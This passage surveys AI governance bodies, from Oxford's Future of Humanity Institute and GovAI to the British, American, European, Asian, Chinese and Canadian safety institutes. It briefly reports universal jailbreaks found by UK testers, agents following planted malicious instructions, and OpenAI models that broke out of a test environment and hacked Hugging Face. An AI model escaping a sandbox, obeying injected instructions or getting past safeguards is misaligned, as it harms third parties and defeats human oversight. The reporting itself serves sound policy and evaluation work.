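In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty, and Sandberg described a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a university spokesperson who called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers but gave no reason. The university's statement to Ough mentioned only its regular reviews of how best to organise research. Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately explained that it lacked the capacity to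 manage the institute.

FHI had reason to complain about how the university handled grants. Its staff once counted 308 emails that it took to get a small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project there, wanted to extend the project to warn the whole world about a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers.

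The faculty had grievances too, and some of the criticism came from FHI's friends. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without filing risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card bought for a guest, and the faculty had to pay the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter calling Bostrom a poor delegator who had put research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes in his memoir that FHI invested too little in those relations.

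A scandal in 2023 weakened the institute further. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic who called the institute's ideology "eugenics on steroids", found a 1996 email in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence. Bostrom published the email with an apology. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded in August 2023 that he did not hold racist views and had apologised sincerely. The email was probably not the main cause of the closure, since the freeze began more than two years before it came to light. According to Bostrom, the university also denied any connection.

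Rules alone do not explain FHI's closure either. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty, outlasted FHI. FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. A university department would have found such an institute hard to manage even with goodwill on both sides.

### GovAI leaves Oxford

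By then the governance programme had left. GovAI gives several founding dates because it grew out of a research group at Yale and the Oxford programme of 2017. It counts from 2016 in its annual reports, but dates the centre itself to 2018 in the history on its website.

GovAI became an independent non-profit in 2021. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI said at the time that Dafoe had a chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and that the university would not let him hold both posts. The two accounts are compatible, since a rule about joint appointments is one of the restrictions that made Oxford awkward for people who wanted to work with industry.

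Ben Garfinkel, who had been with the group for five years, became acting director and later took the job permanently. After GovAI left the university, Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for projects linked to the effective altruism movement, handled its legal and financial affairs until GovAI set up its own American and British entities in 2024. The five members of GovAI's board in 2025 were Toner of CSET, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ding, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Toby Ord, who had spent years at FHI. At least three of the five had worked at FHI or written for it.

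In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explained that London offered a larger pool of recruits, closer contact with policymakers and stronger links to other organisations. An event at the new office that November suggests the move made contact with policymakers easier. It covered the two years since the Bletchley summit, the first intergovernmental meeting on frontier AI. The speakers included Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and Jade Leung, an early member of Dafoe's Oxford team who by then advised the prime minister on AI and was chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute.

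GovAI spent relatively little time with American officials in 2024, but in October 2025 it began its first fellowship in Washington, and at the start of 2026 it was setting up a permanent office there for its fellows and a growing group of researchers. The office would put GovAI, which began as part of an Oxford philosophy institute, close to policymakers in both of the capitals it most wanted to influence.

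### What GovAI studies

GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025. Jonas Freund leads a team on risk management, which studies AI companies' safety frameworks. These set out the dangers the companies will not accept and the precautions they will take. John Halstead leads the threat modelling team, which Luca Righetti started. It estimates how much harm people could do with AI's help. Other researchers work on US policy, economics, regulation and the governance of AI agents.

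One of GovAI's main contributions is the case for governing AI through compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which several GovAI researchers wrote with outside colleagues, argues that chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms because only a few companies make them and governments can detect them, count them and deny them to particular buyers. The same argument supports the export controls that CNAS and CSIS debate. The paper also warns that careless rules could invade privacy and concentrate power.

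Some of the work is closer to ordinary economics. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found similar totals. If so, American companies are probably going to the Gulf for other reasons, such as subsidies or insurance against delays at home. Benjamin Labaschin and colleagues estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of the tasks done by an American company's workforce, or 47% if companies partly build the models into their other software.

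GovAI also advises the companies it studies. Its researchers comment on safety frameworks. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in drafting the EU code that tells the same companies how they can comply with the AI Act. This work gives the group knowledge that outsiders lack and a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. But its researchers have criticised the companies in print. In one paper, they raised concerns about policies that let a developer relax its precautions because a competitor has released a risky model.

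#### Estimating the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic

Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (December 2025) is a good example of the threat modelling team's approach. AI companies test whether their models can help with dangerous biology, but the scores don't show how likely an attack is. Righetti built a simple model to estimate that likelihood from the scores, using past cases of bioterrorism, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

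The central scenario assumes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a STEM bachelor's degree who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps them plan a worrying attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, according to the summary in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Righetti estimates the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion.

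The chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 1.5% if the annual probability is 0.15%, and nearly 10% if it is 1.0%. The figure of 12,000 deaths is an average over many years without such an epidemic and a few in which a great many people die. Dividing it by the increase in annual probability, 0.85 percentage points, gives about 1.4 million deaths for each additional epidemic.

The estimate assumes a level of AI help that Righetti did not claim any existing model provides. The baseline of 0.15% is also a judgement, because lone attackers have caused too few epidemics for anyone to measure a rate. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, reviewed the report and reached similar median figures, though all of them were very uncertain. Their agreement is reassuring but only partly independent, since they were reviewing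 Righetti's reasoning. The estimate is higher if AI helps people discover new viruses, and much lower if companies and governments put good safeguards in place.

Even so, the method gives a company or regulator a way to decide which test results should trigger precautions. Such decisions may be more urgent than experts expected. In another 2025 study, Righetti and other researchers found that language models had already passed capability thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. In 2026 the team planned to publish similar models of cybercrime, chemical weapons and attacks on the electricity grid.

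### Who works in Oxford now

Oxford lost FHI and GovAI's office within about a year, but it still has several groups that work on AI. The nearest successor within the university is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, part of the Oxford Martin School. Robert Trager, a political scientist who studies international agreements on AI, helps lead it. Toby Ord moved there after FHI closed. His recent work, published by GovAI, examines what happens to AI rules when developers improve results by using more compute to run a model, not just to train it. Laws such as California's SB 53 identify the largest developers by training compute, so this shift could let powerful systems fall below the threshold.

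Forethought, a small non-profit, is closer to FHI in spirit. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, works there with Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI research scholar. In 2025 they argued that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that governments should prepare for more than the loss of control over AI. Other Forethought researchers have studied how a small group could use AI to seize power in a democracy. Forethought can do this research, which few ministries would commission, because it doesn't depend on government funding.

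Two larger university institutes focus on other questions. The Oxford Internet Institute, founded in 2001, studies how digital technology affects society. Sandra Wachter and colleagues there did influential work on whether European data protection law entitles people to an explanation of decisions computers make about them. The Institute for Ethics in AI, which the American financier Stephen Schwarzman funded as part of a £150 million gift announced in 2019, applies moral and political philosophy to subjects such as democracy, work and human rights. It belongs to the philosophy faculty that closed FHI, but it hires mainly philosophers and fits the faculty's usual work more easily.

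### Cambridge and the London groups

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, an occasional visitor to FHI, founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to set it up while still working for FHI and became its first executive director. CSER still covers a broad range of dangers, including pandemics, nuclear war and environmental collapse. In 2019 its researcher Shahar Avin led a workshop at FHI that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game that teaches players how competition over advanced AI might unfold.

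The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and FHI was one of its partners. Its staff study present and future uses of AI, and some examine how fiction and film shape what people expect from intelligent machines. Ó hÉigeartaigh now directs its programme on frontier AI, called AI: Futures and Responsibility. The centre brings together people who worry about the harm AI does today and people who worry about much more capable systems, two groups that often ignore each other.

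In London, the Ada Lovelace Institute works mainly on the first group's questions. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, set it up in 2018 to make sure that data and AI benefit people and society. Its topics include facial recognition, AI in health care and public attitudes. It commissioned a legal review by the barrister Matthew Ryder, who concluded in 2022 that British law did not adequately protect people against the misuse of their biometric data and called for new legislation. The institute's agenda is close to that of the AI Now Institute in the United States, whereas the groups in Washington focus on chip smuggling and weapons.

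The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, also in London, works on extreme risks from AI and biology and on how the government manages them. It worked with RAND on the index of biological AI tools. Its 2021 report *Future Proof*, on how Britain could become more resilient to extreme risks, had authors from FHI, CSER and GovAI, including Ord, Leung and Anderljung. Sandberg reports that the Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech. In October 2024 the centre and GovAI held a joint workshop on the government's planned bill to regulate frontier AI.

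Most of these British groups therefore share people as well as interests. This makes it easy to start a project, but a proposal can seem to have independent support from several groups when the same few people are behind their reports.

### How Oxford helped and hindered the field

Oxford mattered most as a place where people from different disciplines could meet. FHI shared its first offices, in Littlegate House, with a university centre for practical ethics. Its researchers worked around a central room full of whiteboards, where anyone could join an argument about AI safety or interstellar war. In 2021 it moved into Trajan House alongside the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar non-profits, and the organisers arranged the lunch room so that their staff would mix. Ough reports that visitors included Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the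 cryptocurrency Ether.

Oxford also attracted young people. From 2018 FHI paid promising researchers to spend two years there without a fixed job, and it funded doctoral students from law, zoology, medicine and engineering as well as philosophy. It did not ask staff to teach and put little pressure on them to publish in academic journals. Few other employers would have let a researcher spend two years working out what counted as an AI governance question. The university's name probably helped FHI recruit and gain access to officials, and staff valued it enough to hesitate about leaving when relations with the faculty went bad.

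The early donors mattered because they tolerated vagueness. Martin's first grants were small, £1.3 million over six years, but they let Bostrom's group choose its own subjects. The much larger 2018 grant was less useful than its size suggests, because the hiring freeze and the faculty's limited administrative capacity left much of it unspent. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is more useful than a large grant.

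University rules did the most damage when the field needed to grow. FHI had to fit new staff into Oxford's pay scales and could rarely appoint senior people from disciplines outside philosophy, a serious handicap in a subject that needs lawyers, engineers and political scientists. Because the university made dismissal difficult, FHI hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to only about 30% of them. Sandberg thinks this kept the standard high and let FHI take risks on unusual candidates. The short contracts also forced most people to look for another job within a couple of years, which spread FHI's ideas to other organisations but made it hard to build a stable team.

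Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty also judged work differently, valuing peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A policy school might have been more sympathetic. CSET, for example, belongs to a university's school of foreign service, whose staff expect to write for government, and its campus is a short taxi ride from the people who read its work.

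Distance from government was a smaller problem while AI governance was mostly theory. FHI researchers gave evidence to Parliament, and several junior staff took temporary posts in government from Oxford. The distance mattered more after 2023, when ministers and officials began to make decisions about AI every week. The journey from Oxford to Whitehall takes about an hour and a half by train, which is manageable for a planned meeting but too long for a conversation after work. GovAI researchers had been seconded to the department responsible for AI even before the move to King's Cross, but the move made it easier for officials to visit them.

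## Government AI institutes, and research groups in Europe, China, Canada and the Asia-Pacific

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British department that took in GovAI's secondees, also runs the best-funded government institute for testing AI. Britain and the United States both announced such institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed over the next two years. Companies show these institutes unreleased models, which most think tanks never see. But the institutes depend on ministers, who can rename them, replace their directors or stop their publications.

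### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a start-up inside government. In mid-2026 it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the name changed along with a stronger emphasis on crime and national security. Its teams still study whether models can evade human control, copy themselves or manipulate people.

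British law gives the AI Security Institute no right to examine a model, so it relies on agreements with the companies. These have worked well. According to DSIT's annual accounts for 2025 to 2026, the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. Its testers often get access to a model before release, when the company can still fix the problems they find. But they cannot delay a release, and a company that disliked their findings could stop cooperating.

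The institute publishes some of its results. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes how the institute's experts found "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, for every system they tested. The time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Regulators can learn from this that safeguards improve when companies invest in them, and that none so far is secure against a patient expert.

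The institute's most lasting effect on standards may come from Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. DSIT calls it an international reference point. A company or foreign institute that adopts Inspect also adopts much of the British way of setting up a test, without any need for legislation.

The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung had given up both full-time jobs, at the institute and as the prime minister's adviser, at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and become the institute's vice-chair. Mint said in an opinion column, *AI oversight*, that the institute had received £240 million in 2025, enough for three to four years at its current rate of spending. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against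 AI risks*. The promise followed several security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

### The US centre and the White House

The American institute has changed its name twice. It opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calling the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses "super intelligence" because it is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

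The centre's mission changed when it was first renamed. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus, which did not include loss of control: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. One of the centre's better-known studies, published in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

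CAISI's access to models nonetheless grew. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that the three companies had joined OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the new administration. The new agreements, dated 5 May 2026, allow tests before and after release. Developers may also hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions help testers find dangerous capabilities that a model's refusals may hide.

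The centre has had much less money for this than Britain's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank whose chip calculations Moolenaar used, put the figure at about $15 million for fiscal year 2026 by adding half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It priced each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had given the centre and concluded that the full list would cost $84 million a year, and a bare minimum $26 million. The White House had asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. IFP also calculated that an American centre with the same share of government spending as the British one would get $850 million, though that figure reflects the size of the US budget more than the cost of testing.

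Instability has probably hurt the centre as much as the shortage of money. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's head, Arvind Raman, became acting director. In June a House committee had approved a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to rename or close the centre.

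The centre still publishes advice on how to test models, but outsiders can no longer see how particular models performed. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd asked two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November the Associated Press was stating as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too strong, because on 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft method in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives to someone attempting a task, such as making a weapon.

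The two officials who received Budd's letter, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, were by then helping to run the centre. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information, Lutnick had invited them to co-manage it around April, and in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that politics might now influence the centre's findings. Others reasonably expected the move to bring influence and money, since the old arrangement had brought little of either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that the centre had been only marginally involved when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the decisions to which its expertise was most relevant.

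### The European AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, is a regulator. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models, obtaining access to them and ordering corrections. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the AI Office handles general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems. The main rules on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

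The national part of this arrangement is behind schedule. By March 2026, months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The central half is short of people. Its A3 unit supervises the most capable models, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff there in July. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an August report in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, put the unit at about 35 of the office's roughly 145 staff and said the job would probably need more than 150. EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for engineers. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The current head, Matthieu Delescluse, is a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience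 and no earlier work in AI safety, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a report by the Croatian outlet tportal that drew on Politico.

In July 2026, days before the office's new powers took effect, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's negotiators in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* described two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and at least some of its recipients were developers of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries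 of their training data.

Requesting documents takes less work than using any of the office's other tools, and a team of 36 can send many requests. Testing a frontier model would take far more people, and the British institute is better equipped to do it, although it has no legal powers. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology worries that headlines about rogue agents will draw all the staff toward cybersecurity and loss of control, leaving no one to monitor the other risks the Act covers.

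### Six smaller institutes

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. It coordinates the work of several ministries and publishes guides, including one on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In late 2025 it had about 30 staff, and the government planned to double that number quickly and eventually reach about 200. Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with the institute in October 2025.

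South Korea's AI safety institute started in November 2024 within a state electronics laboratory and planned to have about 30 researchers. It has a stronger legal basis than most because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute. Singapore instead gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2024.

Canada's institute, launched in November 2024, has C$50 million for its first five years and delegates much of its research to CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics across the country. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub linked to universities and other partners. Australia joined the international network a year before announcing its own institute in November 2025. That institute was due to open in early 2026 with A$29.9 million.

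| Body | Main job | Staff | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and safety research | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised in October 2026 | Before release, by agreement |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Testing, standards, tracking China | Small, with no permanent head (November 2026) | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Before release, by agreement with five companies |
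| European AI Office | Enforcing the AI Act | About 145, of whom about 36 work on frontier models (mid-2026) | Part of the Commission's budget | By legal order since August 2026 |
| Japan | Guidance, coordination of ministries | About 30 (late 2025) | Government agency budget | Voluntary |
| South Korea | Testing, support for the AI Basic Act | About 30 planned (2024) | State laboratory budget | Voluntary |
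| Singapore | Research and test methods | University researchers | S$50 million for the host centre (from 2022) | Voluntary |
| Canada | Research grants and some testing | Small office, outside academics | C$50 million over five years (from 2024) | Voluntary |
| India | Research through partner institutions | Partners' staff | Part of the national AI programme | Voluntary |
| Australia | Testing and advice to regulators | New in 2026 | A$29.9 million (announced 2025) | Voluntary |

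A large gap separates the top three rows from the rest. A developer under commercial pressure has good reason to give early access to the British institute, which can return useful findings within days, but little reason to do the same for six smaller teams. The smaller institutes therefore do better when they offer something the big ones lack, such as tests in Korean or Japanese.

### The network that joins them

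The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: the EU, the UK, the US, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China and India were not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the US had already done, and the UK became its coordinator.

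The network has mostly compared test methods. In one joint exercise, members ran the same safety tests in ten languages and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English and that automatic graders needed human checking. Another exercise tested AI agents on fraud, data leaks and hacking. This work is modest but useful, because when two institutes get different results for the same model, they need to know whether the model or the test caused the difference.

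Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, criticise the institutes as a group. They count eleven members with an average budget of $10 million, and object that the institutes study the dangers of future models while nobody checks the systems that governments already use to score patients, pupils and benefit claimants. The budget figure cannot be a plain average, because Britain alone spends more than $80 million, which would leave less than $30 million for the other ten, a third of it for the American centre. Their objection to what the institutes study is mostly right but overstated for Britain, whose institute also tests models after launch and studies their effects on society.

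They also credit the network with the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But the report came from an expert panel that the UK government convened, as *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) correctly states. Kerry and colleagues defend loose arrangements like the network against proposals for a single global agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They compare such arrangements to the internet, where traffic takes another route if one connection fails.

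The American centre's troubles in 2026 give that comparison some support, because testing continued in London while the centre changed directors. But the US government is the only one with direct authority over most frontier developers, and no other member can take over that role.

### European research groups and the Code of Practice

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank founded in 1983, helped to shape the AI Act before the Commission proposed it. Andrea Renda of CEPS, one of Kerry's co-authors, led a study for the Commission that estimated what the new rules would cost companies. The Commission used it in the impact assessment that accompanied its 2021 proposal. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, drew on the same study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that it had misread their numbers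 by applying the highest estimate to companies that already met many of the requirements.

The Future Society, founded in 2014, works on both sides of the Atlantic. It was early to propose that the EU AI Act treat general-purpose models in tiers, with the strictest duties for the most capable, and the final text does so. Some governments and Commission officials also favoured tiers, so the group deserves at most part of the credit.

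Two French groups are younger. SaferAI, which Siméon Campos founded in 2023, grades AI companies on how well they manage risk and works on technical standards for the EU AI Act. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris trains students and runs campaigns. With The Future Society and a Berkeley research centre, it organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never permit. More than 200 prominent people signed it in September 2025. France also has a state institute, INESIA, which coordinates existing public laboratories and has no staff of its own comparable in size to the British institute's.

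The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the clearest example of what European groups can do. The AI Act sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risk", and leaves the details to a code that companies may sign to show compliance. In September 2024, the AI Office opened the drafting to nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. It divided them into four working groups and appointed thirteen independent experts to chair the groups and write the text.

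In each round, the chairs published a draft, participants commented in writing and at online meetings, and the chairs revised it. Drafts appeared in November, December and March, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The comment periods were short, sometimes about two weeks with holidays in the middle. A group with one or two people working full time on the Act could send detailed amendments each time, as SaferAI, CeSIA and The Future Society did. Groups without such staff had to limit their comments to a paragraph or two.

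Being nearby also brought CEPS paid work in the consortium that helped the AI Office run the process, alongside the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, criticised the choice of consultants that had AI companies as clients. It also objected that the large developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups sat in crowded online meetings and voted on one another's questions. The companies' extra access is easy to explain, since the code would bind them and they had the technical facts, but it gave them more chances to argue for deletions.

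The removal of large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of mandatory risks caused particular anger. The second draft required every signatory with a highly capable model to assess this risk, but the third made that assessment optional. The final code names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These closely match the concerns of RAND, GovAI and the other groups that study extreme risks, but match those of the Ada Lovelace Institute much less well.

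The European code is stricter on outside scrutiny than SB 53, which requires only disclosure. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find anyone qualified. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

None of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs came from a Brussels think tank. At least eight held posts outside the EU, including three at Stanford, two in Canada and others in Britain. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, one of those from Britain, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the Californian report, were both vice-chairs. A strong reputation in the field counted for more than an office near the Commission in deciding who led the drafting. The Brussels groups had influence at a lower level, through amendments, and they are still there now that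 the AI Office has to interpret the text.

In Geneva, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance does a similar job for the United Nations. Founded in 2021, it briefs diplomats, many from missions too small to employ an AI specialist, and it followed the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact of 2024. That agreement led the General Assembly to establish a scientific panel on AI and a regular governmental dialogue in August 2025. The institute had argued for both kinds of body, but so had the UN's own advisers.

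### China's institutes and their ties to the state

In China, the people who study AI's risks often also advise the government on AI. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, chaired the expert committee that issued the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 on behalf of the science ministry. One of its eight principles, "agile governance", meaning rules that officials revise as the technology changes, comes from Xue's academic field.

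The drawback for Chinese researchers is a narrower range of permitted disagreement. China's national standard on generative AI security lists 31 risks that companies must test for, and the first group consists of content that violates "core socialist values". Scholars can dispute how to measure a risk or how heavily to burden small firms, but they can't publicly question why political censorship belongs in a safety standard. Western foundations also find it harder to support a Chinese group than one in London, because a 2017 law places overseas non-profits under police supervision and requires them to have an official Chinese sponsor.

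Most of the other institutions also have state backing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city, trains models and hosts safety meetings. The city also backs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in 2024. Its head, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who served on the UN's advisory body on AI. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong leads a technical group that works on alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people intend. The group has released widely used training data for alignment.

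Concordia AI, a social enterprise that Brian Tse founded in Beijing in 2020, is the main exception. Much of what English-speaking researchers know about Chinese AI safety comes from its *State of AI Safety in China* reports. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. For dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, the framework sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should never cross. The laboratory then tested a range of models against these lines and reported that none had crossed a red line.

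Two months later, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It covered loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction at much greater length than the 2024 version. Concordia, Zeng and the Tsinghua scholars had been raising these subjects for years, so their influence is plausible. But the committee does not explain its reasons in public, and debates abroad had also turned toward these risks.

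#### Who speaks for China abroad

China has no single counterpart to the British institute. In February 2025, around the Paris AI summit, several of these institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research institute under the industry ministry. The association relies on staff from its members, and its main purpose is to give foreign institutes a point of contact in China. This also suits the Chinese government, which can let the association explore a position without being bound by it.

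Governments outside China have a similar problem, because official contact is limited. Kerry and colleagues describe cooperation between the US and China as tentative and narrow. Unofficial meetings between experts, known as Track II dialogues, partly make up for this. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and a Tsinghua centre founded by Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, have discussed AI in weapons and nuclear command. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue had helped prepare for this agreement, though the two governments had their own reasons to agree on something so uncontroversial.

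The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and others signed a statement with five red lines, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous to release. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed their own commitments under an industry alliance. None of these promises is enforceable, and the statement was only one influence on them, but the scientists' unofficial meeting produced a vocabulary that companies in China and elsewhere could use.

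The European AI Office may soon matter more to Chinese developers than any dialogue. Its rules cover Moonshot and DeepSeek if they offer their models in the EU, and Chinese companies that do so will have to answer a foreign regulator's detailed questions about safety.

### Canada

Canada has influenced other countries' rules more than its own. Its proposed AI law died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. By then, Bengio was chairing the working group that drafted the European code's section on technical measures against systemic risk. The code is the clearest example of a Canadian researcher's work becoming part of a rule.

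Bengio is based at Mila, a Montreal institute that links several universities and has hundreds of researchers, most of whom work on machine learning in general. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million from donors, to build an AI system that has no goals of its own. The system would estimate how likely a claim is to be true, and other developers could use it to judge whether an agent's next action might cause harm. LawZero is an engineering project and would affect policy only if the system works.

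The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) is a conventional think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Jim Balsillie, who helped run the company behind the BlackBerry phone, founded it in 2001. Its Global AI Risks Initiative, under Duncan Cass-Beggs, proposed in 2024 that countries negotiate a framework convention on AI, a treaty that would state common aims first and add binding protocols later, as the climate treaties did. This would let work start before the great powers agree on details. Kerry and colleagues doubt that a treaty could move quickly enough, and governments have not yet begun negotiating one on these lines.

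### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia

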